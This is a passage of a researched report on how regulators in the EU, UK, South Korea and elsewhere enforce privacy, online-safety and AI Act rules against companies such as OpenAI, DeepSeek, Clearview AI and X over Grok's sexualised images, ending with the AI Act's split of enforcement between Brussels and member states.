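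The ruling also gives foreign companies a reason to time the opening of an EU office. Until a company opens one, it faces a separate case in every country that objects to its product. Once an authority recognises the office, all those cases may move to one regulator, even if the others are close to a decision. Christakis and Monga would like the EU's Court of Justice to settle the question. The Rome judgment is a first-instance ruling by a single judge, and as of June 2026 the Garante could still appeal to Italy's highest court, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*.

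The €15 million fine was the only final GDPR penalty in Europe over the launch of ChatGPT, and when it was annulled, no other European authority had published a final decision on that period. Outside the EU, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) had fined OpenAI 3.6 million won, less than $3,000, in July 2023 for failing to report the March bug promptly.

### Where Italy can still act alone

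The Garante has continued to pursue AI companies without an EU establishment. In 2025 it fined Luka, the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million, which Luka has challenged in court, according to the Garante's press release *AI*. In July 2026 the Garante fined another American company, Character Technologies, €158,000 over Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI* lists poor information for users, weak safeguards for children and the late appointment of an EU representative among the breaches. The GDPR requires many foreign companies to name a representative as a local contact, but appointing one does not create an establishment or give the company a lead authority.

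Even a company with an Irish headquarters can face the Garante directly if the case falls under a different law. In November 2026 the Garante fined Meta's Irish company €805 million because the Facebook app on Android phones had, without specific consent, read users' photo galleries to suggest pictures to post. Meta argued that the case belonged to Ireland. imgpress' *Facebook* (2026) reports that the Garante rejected this argument because it had applied Italy's version of the EU's ePrivacy directive, which protects information stored on a person's device and has no one-stop shop. The Garante gave Meta 60 days to turn the feature off by default and ask for consent separately. The case did not cover whether Meta used the photos to train AI, which Meta denies, but the Garante may separately examine a newer feature that processes gallery photos in the cloud.

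### The Board's opinion on AI models

A lead authority can get companies to change their practices without fining them. In June 2024, after talks with the Irish authority, Meta paused its plan to train language models on public posts by adults in Europe. The Irish authority also took X to court that summer over the use of Europeans' posts to train Grok, and X agreed to stop. But the Irish authority did not want to decide alone how the GDPR applies to AI models, so it asked the EDPB for an opinion. The EDPB adopted Opinion 28/2024 that December.

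The first question was whether a trained model contains personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority had argued that a language model does not, because it stores fragments of language as numbers and keeps no records about people. The Board said this is not always true. A model counts as anonymous, it said, only if the chance that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set, or obtain it by asking the model questions, is insignificant. An authority must consider every method that people are reasonably likely to use, and the developer must be able to document its claim that the model is anonymous.

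The Board then confirmed that a developer may rely on legitimate interests, and so may not need each person's consent. The developer has to pass three tests:

- It must have a lawful and specific interest, such as building an assistant for customers.
- It must need the personal data for that purpose. If it could build the assistant with less, it fails the test.
- Its interest must not be outweighed by the rights of the people concerned. Here an authority looks at what those people could reasonably expect, for example whether they had made the data public, and at safeguards such as an easy way to object.

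The Irish authority had also asked what happens if a developer trained a model unlawfully. The Board said that if the developer later makes the model truly anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to its operation. Otherwise, the breach may also make later use of the model unlawful. The Board said another company that deploys the model should check how the developer obtained the data. Authorities can fine the developer or order it to delete the dataset or even the model.

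The Board's opinion leaves most of the difficult judgements to national authorities. The Board set no numerical threshold for an "insignificant" chance of extraction and did not say that any particular model met that standard. It also did not cover the rules on especially sensitive data, such as health records, which web scraping easily picks up. Two authorities could therefore apply the opinion faithfully to the same model and reach different results. Meta resumed its training in May 2025 with clearer notices, an easier way to object, and measures to remove identifying details and filter the model's output.

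### Three responses to DeepSeek

DeepSeek was a harder case than OpenAI because it had no European office and, according to its privacy policy, stored users' data in China. On 28 January 2025 the Garante gave the two Chinese companies behind the chatbot 20 days to explain what data they collected, where they had obtained it, on what legal basis they used it and whether they kept it in China.

The companies answered that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. On 30 January the Garante called the reply completely insufficient and ordered the companies to stop processing Italian users' data immediately. It had used the same power against ChatGPT, but DeepSeek did not negotiate its return as OpenAI had. The Cross-Border Data Forum described the ban as still in force in March 2026.

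People in Italy could still reach DeepSeek's website despite the ban. In June 2025 Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, opened a separate case over the lack of clear warnings that the chatbot can give false answers. DeepSeek offered to improve the warnings, and the authority closed the case in January 2026 without finding an infringement. DeepSeek was therefore willing to work with an Italian regulator when it could easily satisfy the regulator's concerns.

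South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) sent DeepSeek questions at the end of January 2025. DeepSeek appointed a local representative, admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean law, and on 15 February accepted the PIPC's recommendation to suspend new downloads. People who already had the app could keep using it, and the website remained available.

In April the PIPC reported that DeepSeek had sent Korean users' data to companies in China and the United States without the users' consent. The data included the text users typed, which went to Volcano Engine, a cloud company owned by TikTok's parent, ByteDance. DeepSeek said it had used Volcano Engine to improve security and the user experience, and that it had stopped sending the text on 10 April. The PIPC recommended that DeepSeek have the transferred text destroyed, establish a legal basis for sending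 data abroad, and publish its privacy policy in Korean. Under Korean law, such a recommendation has the force of an order once the company accepts it. DeepSeek revised its policy, and the app returned to Korean stores on 28 April.

In Germany, the Berlin data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, tried to act against DeepSeek through the app stores because it was transferring users' data to China. If the EU has not found that a country protects data adequately, the GDPR allows companies to send data there only under certain safeguards. Kamp found that DeepSeek had not shown that Chinese authorities' access to the data met European standards. In May 2025 she asked the company to comply with the rules, stop the transfers or withdraw its apps from German stores, but it did none of these.

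On 27 June Kamp reported the apps to Apple and Google as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms. The act requires a platform to assess such a notice and decide what to do, but the notice is not a removal order. Apple and Google, which both have large European businesses, risk liability for the content if they ignore a well-founded notice. But Kamp had left the decision to two private companies, which could disagree with her reading of the GDPR.

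| Authority | What it did | What it depended on |
|---|---|---|
| Garante (Italy) | Ordered DeepSeek to stop using Italians' data | DeepSeek's obedience, and the app's absence from Italian stores |
| PIPC (South Korea) | Recommended a suspension, then set terms for the app's return | DeepSeek's wish to stay in the market |
| Berlin commissioner (Germany) | Reported the apps to Apple and Google | The app stores' own assessment |

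The PIPC probably succeeded because DeepSeek wanted to keep its Korean users, not because the PIPC had stronger powers than the Garante. None of the three measures applied to DeepSeek's model weights, which the company had published for anyone to download, so a German firm could run the model on its own servers without sending data to China. In June 2026 Christakis and Monga counted about a dozen European authorities investigating DeepSeek in parallel, still without a lead authority. If DeepSeek opened an EU office and the other countries' courts followed the Rome judgment, those authorities would have to hand over their cases.

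### Joint statements by privacy authorities

Authorities outside the EU have no common procedure, so they have mostly issued joint statements. In June 2023 the G7 data protection authorities declared that existing privacy law applies to generative AI. They listed what they expected of developers, such as a legal basis for training and safeguards against leaking personal data. That October the Global Privacy Assembly, a worldwide association of privacy authorities, adopted a similar resolution.

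The 2023 statement on scraping produced the clearest practical result. Its signatories sent it to the owners of YouTube, TikTok, Facebook, LinkedIn, Weibo and X and asked how they protected users' data. Most of the companies replied, and some met the authorities. In October 2024 a larger group of 16 authorities published a follow-up. They reported that the companies already used many of the recommended protections, and said that platforms must obey privacy law when they train AI on their own users' posts.

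The authorities thus obtained explanations from several companies without opening a formal investigation in each country. They did not establish how many protections the companies had added because of the statement and how many they already had. The statements also gave the authorities no new power to make an unwilling company pay or comply.

### Clearview AI and unpaid fines

European authorities have faced that problem for years with Clearview AI, the American facial recognition company. Because Clearview had no European establishment, it had no lead authority. Each authority could therefore act alone, and five imposed fines.

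| Country | Fine | Later developments |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, 2022 | €20 million | No reply or payment as of 2025 |
| UK, 2022 | £7.5 million | Jurisdiction still in dispute; Clearview has permission for a further appeal |
| Greece, 2022 | €20 million | No known payment |
| France, 2022 | €20 million | The authority added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had not shown that it had complied |
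| Netherlands, 2024 | €30.5 million | Clearview did not object in time to keep its right to appeal; it risks up to €5.1 million more for non-compliance |

Clearview's fines in euros total almost €96 million. The main obstacle in the EU cases is now enforcement rather than jurisdiction, because Clearview has no European office, bank account or customers through which the authorities could put pressure on it. A larger fine does not help if the company ignores it. Clearview has been more responsive to American courts. In 2022 it settled a lawsuit in Illinois by agreeing not to sell access to its database of faces to most private companies anywhere in the United States.

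Some Europeans have therefore taken aim at the people who run Clearview. When the Dutch authority announced its fine, it said it was investigating whether it could hold the company's directors personally liable. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers in Austria, where some breaches of data protection law are crimes. If prosecutors take up the case, the managers could be arrested if they travel to Europe.

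## The response of regulators to Grok's sexualised images

X, Elon Musk's social network, is easier for European authorities to reach than Clearview AI because it serves Europe through an Irish company. At the end of 2025, X's users began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. *Regulators Are Going After Grok and X* (Jahangir, 2026) lists at least eight countries whose governments or regulators had acted by 26 January. More cases followed, including two American lawsuits in November. As of early December, however, no authority is known to have fined X or Grok's developer, xAI, over the images.

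### What happened in January 2026

X users could tag Grok's account under somebody's photo, ask for a change and receive the altered picture as a public reply. The Independent dates the feature to 29 December 2025 and reports that users could have Grok remove people's clothes, dress them in bikinis or put them in sexual poses. xAI also offers Grok as a separate app and website.

X at first put the responsibility on its users. A spokesperson quoted by TechSpot said anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. On 9 January X restricted the feature to paying users. Five days later it announced that the Grok account could no longer edit images of real people in revealing clothing, according to RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images* (2026). X also promised to stop users from generating such images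 in countries where they are illegal. The separate Grok app was reportedly still undressing people in images about a week later, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

The best-known estimate of the scale comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit. It randomly sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok produced between 29 December and 9 January. An AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65 per cent, as sexualised. A table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the corresponding estimate for the full total as 3,002,712. That is about 190 a minute. The CCDH used the same method to estimate that some 23,000 images appeared to show children.

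Because the sample is large, chance should move the three million figure by only about 1 per cent either way. The estimate for children is less certain because it corresponds to only about 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could move it by about a fifth. The software may also have misclassified some images, especially when distinguishing children from young adults in artificial pictures. A sexualised image is not necessarily illegal, so the three million figure does not show how many images broke the law.

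Two other analyses broadly support these findings. The New York Times (2026) counted only sexualised images of women and conservatively estimated that there were 1.8 million, or 41 per cent of the posts it reviewed. The research group AI Forensics looked at 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the last week of December. Computer Weekly reports that 53 per cent contained people in "minimal attire", 81 per cent of whom appeared to be women.

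### Who acted, and under which law

The table lists the main cases by date. A date in the last column shows when that status was reported.

| Date in 2026 | Agency | Law | Power used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 January | India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology | Information Technology Act | Warning that X could lose its legal protection for users' posts | X blocked over 3,500 items and deleted over 600 accounts; officials wanted more (26 January) |
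| 10 January | Indonesia's Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs | Rules on online content and the registration of providers | Block on Grok | Conditional return from 1 February |
| 11 January | Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission | Communications and Multimedia Act | Block on Grok | Access restored in late January |
| 12 January | Ofcom (UK) | Online Safety Act | Investigation, with requests for information | Open, with no provisional decision (2 December) |
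| 15 January | Privacy Commissioner of Canada | Federal private-sector privacy law | Wider investigation of X, with xAI added | Open (26 January) |
| By 26 January | eSafety Commissioner (Australia) | Online Safety Act 2021 | Request for details of safeguards | No formal proceedings (26 January) |
| By 26 January | Brazil's consumer agency, data protection authority and federal prosecutors | Consumer, data protection and other laws | Joint warning with a 30-day deadline | Deadline still running (26 January) |
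| 26 January | European Commission | Digital Services Act (DSA) | Formal proceedings against X | Undecided (3 December) |
| 3 February | Information Commissioner's Office, ICO (UK) | Data protection law | Investigation of X and xAI | No known decision |
| 3 February | Paris prosecutors | French criminal law | Search of X's Paris office; summons to Musk | Investigation continuing (March) |
| 17 February | Data Protection Commission (Ireland) | GDPR | Inquiry into X's Irish company | No known decision |
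| 23 November | Attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon | State consumer protection laws | Lawsuits against several Musk companies | Pending |

### One picture, several legal questions

Suppose a man in Manchester finds a colleague's holiday photo on X and asks Grok to undress her. The result appears under her post.

Ofcom's role is to judge whether a service has taken appropriate steps to protect people in the UK, as it said when it launched its investigation into X. It does not decide what should happen to individual pictures. It would therefore want X's risk assessment, the records of its safety tests and the time it took to remove sexualised images. If a user had made such an image in the separate Grok app and kept it to himself, Ofcom could not have investigated its creation.

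The ICO is investigating whether X and xAI handled the woman's personal data lawfully and built in enough safeguards against harmful images of her. Its inquiry also covers the separate app. Canada's Privacy Commissioner is examining whether the companies had valid consent to use people's data, but the Canadian law is weaker because the commissioner cannot impose a fine under it.

Police would be more interested in the user who requested or shared an image. Sharing an intimate image of someone without consent was already a crime in Britain, even if AI had made it, and Ofcom notes that creating or requesting one has also been illegal since 6 February. But prosecutors can also pursue a company or its managers. French prosecutors had been investigating X since 2025 and added Grok's sexual images to the case in January. On 3 February they searched X's Paris office and summoned Musk to a voluntary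 interview in April. X denied wrongdoing. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a *Le Monde* report that by March prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the deepfake controversy to inflate X's value.

Consumer law concerns how a company designs and sells its product. The Virginia lawsuit alleges that Musk's companies removed standard safeguards and marketed a "spicy mode" to win users for a product that lagged behind its rivals. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports that SpaceXSI, the AI subsidiary of Musk's SpaceX, replied that it had promptly tightened its protections when "bad actors" misused the tool, and that it reports offenders to the police.

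These differences limit how agencies can share evidence. Ofcom needs legal authority to pass X's confidential answers to a foreign agency. French criminal investigations are secret by law. A criminal court may also bar prosecutors from using answers that a company had to give to a regulator, because suspects have a right not to incriminate themselves. Virginia's attorney general has to obtain internal documents through an American court. X may therefore have to produce much the same safety records several times, and two authorities could reach different conclusions because they hold different evidence.

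The EU's common procedures have reduced the number of cases under each law. RPC explains that when the Commission opens proceedings under the DSA, national regulators can no longer enforce that law over the same suspected breaches. Ireland's Data Protection Commission is the lead authority for X under the GDPR because X's main EU establishment is in Dublin. But neither procedure merges a DSA case with a GDPR case, and neither binds a French prosecutor, so X still faces three sets of proceedings inside the EU. In Britain it faces two, one from Ofcom and one from the ICO, although both belong to the same regulators' forum and say they are in close contact.

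### The network of online safety regulators

Online safety regulators could have coordinated their response through an existing international body, the Global Online Safety Regulators Network. The agencies of Australia, Fiji, Ireland and the UK founded it in November 2022, and regulators from France, South Korea, South Africa, Slovakia and the Netherlands later joined. Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, was chairing it in January 2026.

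The network published a position paper that month, while its members were dealing with Grok, but the subject was age assurance, meaning the ways a service can find out whether a user is a child. According to Jahangir, the paper sets out four principles. Age checks should:

- be accurate and fair;
- respect users' rights and data protection law;
- let services offer children and adults different experiences;
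- be enforceable.

The paper also warns companies against exploiting gaps between jurisdictions, which it calls "regulatory forum shopping". Its principles could help keep children from seeing pornography on X, but they would not help with the main complaint about Grok, which was that adult users altered photos of women.

The network cannot open an investigation, demand documents or fine anyone. Its members can share information only as far as their own laws allow. An Ofcom spokesperson told Jahangir that members continued to cooperate, but within the limits set by national frameworks and restrictions on sharing information. Australia's eSafety Commissioner said it was working closely with other regulators that had seen similar patterns, but no agency would describe those contacts. Regulators may have good reasons not to discuss open cases, so their silence does not show that they rarely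 worked together.

South Korea's member, the Korea Communications Standards Commission, had earlier suggested that the network could develop into a platform for joint investigations and enforcement. In the Grok case, one team might have tested the chatbot and examined X's safety records for all the members, and each regulator could then have applied its own law to the findings. The Korean commission acknowledged that joint work would depend on whether members were willing and legally able to take part.

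A joint investigation would suit some questions better than others. Regulators could work together to establish whether Grok undresses people in photos when asked, since the answer should be much the same in Seoul and London unless X has geoblocked the feature. But a foreign regulator cannot decide for Ofcom whether X took "proportionate measures" under British law. Members would also have to agree on who could demand documents from X, and their legislatures might have to pass new laws to let them share confidential ones. Even then, the network would cover only online safety, so the privacy authorities, prosecutors and consumer agencies in the table would still need their own arrangements.

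### Quick promises and slow decisions

Indonesia and Malaysia were the first to block Grok. The Malaysian regulator restored access in less than two weeks, after X added safety measures. Indonesia required changes to Grok's content moderation and formal registration as a provider of electronic systems before Grok could return. X's representatives met ministry officials and promised improvements that would comply with Indonesian law.

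The blocks' effect on Grok is harder to judge. X had already restricted the feature to paying users on 9 January, the day before Indonesia's block. The stronger restrictions of 14 January followed both blocks, but they also followed Ofcom's decision to investigate, India's warning and worldwide press coverage. X did not say which of these had persuaded it. Threats from Brazil and India may have added to the pressure, though neither country blocked Grok.

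The promises did not end the problem. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit AI-generated content was still on Grok. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites tests by Reuters in which Grok still produced sexualised images of people, even when users said the subjects had not consented. A regulator that lifts a block based on a promise has to keep testing the product or be ready to block it again.

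Ofcom also began quickly. It contacted X on 5 January, opened its investigation a week later and sent its first legally binding requests for information the week after that. But by early December it had not issued even a provisional decision. If Ofcom finds reasonable grounds to believe that X broke the law, it must send X a provisional notice and consider its reply before making a final decision.

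In October Ofcom narrowed the case. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that investigators had found that some accounts could view pornography without proof that their users were adults. This happened only under specific conditions and was not directly connected with the reports about Grok. X fixed the fault immediately. Ofcom then stopped investigating whether X had met its duties to protect children from harmful content, without making a finding, so that it could progress faster on illegal content. The case still covers intimate images shared without consent and child sexual abuse material. Ofcom said it aimed to publish another update before the end of the year.

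An investigation can change a service before it produces a decision. It can also examine how a company makes choices, which a regulator doesn't have to do to impose a short block. The DSA requires large platforms to assess the risks of their services, and X has published three annual reports on those risks. Vergnolle found that none mentioned Grok. In one of them, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that the reports should have covered Grok because it is either part of X's service or a system related to it. If the Commission agrees, other platforms will find it harder to leave a chatbot out of their reports.

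The Commission is also examining whether X submitted the required risk assessment before it launched Grok's features in the EU. It has extended an older investigation of X's recommender system, which chooses the posts that users see and now relies on Grok. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover, but the process can be slow. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaching the DSA's transparency rules, almost two years after opening that case. Vergnolle sees the Grok case as an easier test, because few people dispute that child sexual abuse material is illegal. The American government is pressing the Commission to enforce the DSA less strictly.

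The threat of a large fine may influence X even before a decision, since the company has customers and an office in Europe. But a fine in 2027 would do little for someone whose picture spread in January 2026. Regulators need a way to stop the harm while they decide whether a company broke the law.

### Should regulators block first?

If a court ordered British internet providers to block X, it would cut off millions of people who had done nothing wrong, including those who use X for news and political argument. In February, Ofcom said that the law sets a high bar for such orders and that it was unlikely to seek them routinely, given their effect on freedom of expression. Musk had already accused the British authorities of censorship, according to the headline of Belanger (2026), *UK probes X over Grok CSAM scandal; Elon Musk cries censorship*.

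Ofcom answers the charge of censorship by saying that it does not tell platforms which posts or accounts to remove. That fairly describes its normal work, but it is a less convincing defence of a block, which removes every post at once. A better reply is that a regulator can target less than the whole network, as Indonesia and Malaysia did when they blocked Grok but not X. This protects most lawful speech, but Grok also answers on X, so blocking only its website and app leaves it available there. An order to switch off the editing of real people's photos would be narrower still, because it would not affect Grok's written answers. However, only the company can carry out that order, so the regulator may still need to threaten a block.

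Another objection is that fair process requires letting a company see and answer the evidence before the state closes its service, because a regulator can misread a product or rely on a faulty press report. In Britain, Ofcom can get an interim court order during an investigation only if it shows that the company is probably breaching its duties and that the harm is too serious to leave until the investigation ends. The court must also find the order proportionate.

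These safeguards make a quick block difficult. In October, Griffiths told a House of Lords committee that Ofcom needs almost as much evidence for an interim order as for a full one. Because the breach must also be continuing, a company can avoid an order by withdrawing a feature it could easily bring back. Griffiths suggested that Parliament could lower the threshold to reasonable suspicion in urgent cases and allow orders before a breach resumes. Even with those changes, the process would go through the courts and would not be especially fast, so he also raised the idea of letting Ofcom itself order a service to take urgent temporary steps.

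The case for a power to act on suspicion is that delay can also harm people's rights. Grok produced millions of images in less than two weeks, and a person cannot take back a picture that strangers have copied. It is much easier for a company to restore a feature after a mistaken order. But a government could use the power against speech it merely dislikes, especially in a country where courts seldom rule against ministers. The power would be easier to defend if Parliament limited it to a named function and a short period, and if a judge reviewed each order within days.

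### The EU ban

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that make child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers systems that make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. It forbids placing such a system on the market, putting it into service or using it (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

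The consent must be specific to generating or manipulating the image, so a woman who posts a holiday photo has not agreed to let anyone digitally undress her. The ban does not cover sexual pictures of invented adults, because it applies only to identifiable people.

The ban extends beyond apps sold for this purpose. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) reports that providers may not put an AI system on the EU market without adequate technical safeguards against such material, which could include safe prompt design or software that detects abuse. A general image generator such as Grok could therefore break the law if its safeguards are too weak. The standard for adequate safeguards is not yet settled, and the Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (Techkoll,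 2026). The ban does not cover the images Grok generated in January 2026, before it took effect, and the Commission still has to judge that case under the DSA.

Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another law or should have enforced those it had. The ban does add to the DSA, under which the Commission has to examine how a very large platform assessed and reduced its risks. The ban concerns the AI system itself and applies to small providers as well as to X. It also forbids making the image, whether or not anyone posts it. But officials still have to find the providers, many of which are small websites, and make them obey.

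The Commission has started with the large companies through which people find these apps. It sent Apple, Google and Meta formal requests for information about what they were doing to stop the apps spreading. Berlin's data protection commissioner had turned to Apple and Google for similar reasons when DeepSeek ignored her. Pressure on app stores and advertisers is less useful against a website that people can open directly.

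Nine of the ten most popular "nudification" sites were still available in the EU on the day the ban took effect, according to research for Green members of the European Parliament reported in NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The ten sites had received more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, including over six million from the EU. The only site that appeared to have gone offline was governed by the law of Estonia, an EU country.

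## How the EU AI Act divides enforcement between Brussels and 27 countries

National authorities will have to deal with most of those small websites, because the AI Office in Brussels supervises only a limited group of AI systems besides the general-purpose models. The EU changed this division of responsibility in July 2026, a few days before much of the AI Act became enforceable. The deadline for member states to name their authorities had passed almost a year earlier, but in June two-thirds of the 27 had still not finished doing so.

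### Who enforces what

Much of the Act's enforcement system comes from EU product safety law. Under that law, a company whose lift or toy meets the rules may sell it throughout the EU, and national market surveillance authorities check goods on sale and remove dangerous ones. These authorities now do the same for AI. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, they can examine a provider's documents, data sets and source code, require corrections and impose penalties. Anyone with grounds to think a company has broken the Act may complain to them.

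Apart from its outright bans, the Act's strictest duties for AI systems apply to those it classes as high-risk. These include systems for sensitive uses, such as recruitment, and AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Some high-risk systems need approval from an outside testing body before sale, and a notifying authority vets and monitors those bodies. The developer of a recruitment tool checks its own compliance, so officials may not examine the tool until employers are using it.

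| Body | Role under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Market surveillance authorities (national) | Investigate AI systems on sale or in use; order corrections or withdrawal; impose fines |
| Notifying authorities (national) | Approve and monitor the bodies that test some high-risk systems |
| Data protection authorities (national) | Keep their GDPR powers; in some countries, such as Denmark and Malta, also act as market surveillance authorities |
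| Bodies that protect fundamental rights (national) | Obtain documents about AI systems to enforce their own laws, for example on discrimination |
| AI Office (EU) | Supervises general-purpose AI models and certain AI systems |
| European Data Protection Supervisor (EU) | Supervises AI that the EU's own institutions use |
| AI Board (EU) | Brings together one representative per member state to coordinate and advise |

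Market surveillance authorities compare their work in a subgroup of the AI Board. If they disagree about an AI system, the Commission decides. The Board cannot settle a case by a binding vote, as the European Data Protection Board can.

### What moved to Brussels in 2026

The original Act gave the AI Office a role when one company supplied both an AI system and the general-purpose model behind it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) made that role exclusive and extended it to systems whose developer belongs to the same corporate group as the model's developer. The AI Office also took over supervision of AI, such as Grok's account on X, that is built into very large online platforms and search engines, because the Commission already supervises those services under the Digital Services Act.

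The exceptions are areas where a specialist regulator is likely to know more. National authorities still supervise AI in products with their own safety laws, AI that helps run critical infrastructure, AI for the administration of justice, and certain systems that police forces, border agencies and financial institutions provide. Recruitment tools are not among the exceptions, so if OpenAI sold one based on its own model, the AI Office would supervise OpenAI, while national authorities would supervise the employers who used it.

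The AI Office has all the powers of a market surveillance authority over the systems it supervises. Its officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records and seal rooms, with help from the national authority and, if necessary, the police. The office can also make a company's promises legally binding. If a company defies an order, the office can impose a daily penalty of up to 5 per cent of the company's average daily income or turnover. Only the EU's Court of Justice can review the legality of these decisions.

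A national authority that suspects a breach by one of these companies can send the AI Office a reasoned request to investigate. The office has four months to say whether it will act. If it declines, it must explain why. The national authority cannot then take over the case, although it could under the GDPR.

### Later dates for high-risk systems

The July regulation passed by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). It also gave companies more time by moving the start of the high-risk duties for sensitive uses, including recruitment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than first planned.

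The regulation attributes the delay to a lack of technical standards explaining how companies can comply, and to governments missing their deadline for appointing national authorities.

A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin will be exempt unless its design later changes significantly. A company with a nearly finished recruitment tool therefore has a reason to launch it before December 2027 and change it as little as possible afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change, and the Act's bans apply to old systems too.

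National authorities already have other parts of the Act to enforce. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* reports that since 2 August 2026, chatbots have had to identify themselves as AI and deepfakes have had to be labelled.

### A recruitment tool in four countries

Suppose that in early 2028 a company in Lithuania launches a tool that ranks job applicants, and employers in Cyprus, Finland and Ireland buy it. The tool is based on a language model from an unrelated American developer, so national authorities are in charge.

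A woman in Cyprus complains that the tool marks down applicants who have taken career breaks. Cyprus's market surveillance authority is its Commissioner of Communications, who must evaluate the tool if there is sufficient reason to think it endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission's text of *Article 79* sets no deadline for this evaluation. The commissioner must also cooperate with the Cypriot bodies that protect fundamental rights. Since July 2026 those bodies have had to request AI Act documents through the market surveillance authority, although they can still approach a company directly if another law allows it.

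The commissioner finds that the company trained the tool on data that did not meet the Act's quality standards, and orders it to fix or withdraw the tool within 15 working days at most. Because the tool is on sale abroad, the commissioner also informs the Commission and the other member states. The company has to correct the tool throughout the EU, so an order from Cyprus can also solve the problem for applicants in Helsinki and Dublin.

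If the company does nothing, the commissioner must temporarily restrict or ban the tool in Cyprus. The commissioner then sends the other states the details of the breach and the company's arguments. Employers in Finland and Ireland can keep using the tool unless their own authorities step in.

The other authorities and the Commission have three months to object. If none does, the Cypriot measure counts as justified and every country must take suitable action against the tool. Suppose Lithuania's authority objects because it blames the bias on one employer's settings. Under the European Commission's *Article 81*, the Commission then consults the Cypriot authority and the company, and has six months from Cyprus's notice to decide. If it supports Cyprus, all member states must restrict the tool; otherwise, Cyprus must lift its ban.

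A contested case could therefore take about seven months from the first order to an EU-wide decision, plus the time needed for the evaluation. The procedure is faster for practices that the Act bans, such as making sexual images of people without their consent. In those cases, authorities have 30 days to object and the Commission has 60 days to decide.

Lithuania's authority has no special status as the company's home regulator. Under the GDPR, Cyprus would normally have to wait for the lead authority's draft decision. The AI Act lets the country where the harm appears act first. This avoids a backlog at one regulator but may leave a company facing several national measures at once. Authorities can reduce that risk by working together from the start. The Future of Life Institute's *Recital 160* provides for joint investigations when certain high-risk systems pose a serious risk in two or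 more countries.

Cyprus would have much less control if the American developer bought the Lithuanian company, even if the tool and its effect on applicants stayed the same. The tool and the model would then come from the same corporate group, so the AI Office would supervise the developer and Cyprus could only ask the office to investigate.

### One authority or fifteen

Member states may organise their share of enforcement as they like. Cyprus chose the simplest arrangement, making its Commissioner of Communications the only market surveillance authority, the notifying authority and the contact point for other countries.

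Ireland instead spread the work across existing regulators. Euronews (2025) reported that Ireland had designated about 15 authorities and called itself one of the few countries fully ready to enforce the Act. Four bodies act as notifying authorities, and the enterprise minister became the contact point until a new national AI office could take over, which the government planned for August 2026. A bank using AI in Ireland can deal with a regulator that already knows banking, but a company selling one tool to banks, hospitals and employers may have to deal with several regulators.

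Other countries fall between these two. Italy gave the main role to its National Cybersecurity Agency, not to the Garante. The Netherlands proposes ten authorities, two of which would coordinate the others.

The deadline for naming both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority was 2 August 2025. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks, published the most recent full count on 17 June 2026:

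| Status | Number | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Both authorities designated | 9 | Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta, Slovenia |
| Proposed, announced or only partly designated | 12 | Czech Republic, France, Germany, Latvia, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Spain, Sweden |
| None designated | 6 | Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia, Greece |

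Even this count is open to dispute. The institute lists Denmark as complete because a law that took effect in August 2025 named its authorities. A year later, B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark had not appointed a national supervisor. In March 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), the Commission's list of contact points had entries for only eight of the 27 countries, and Denmark was not one of them.

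The law firm CMS reaches a very different total in *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*. Its count includes agencies, such as Greece's recycling agency and a regional inspectorate in Madeira, that already police products across 38 categories. These agencies may well come across AI in the goods they inspect, but they are little help to a job applicant with a complaint about recruitment software in a country that has appointed nobody to handle it.

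The Commission can start legal proceedings against a country that misses the deadline for appointing an authority. Until it appoints one, the country has nobody to object when another country bans a product, or to make sure local companies stop using the product.

### The problems officials describe

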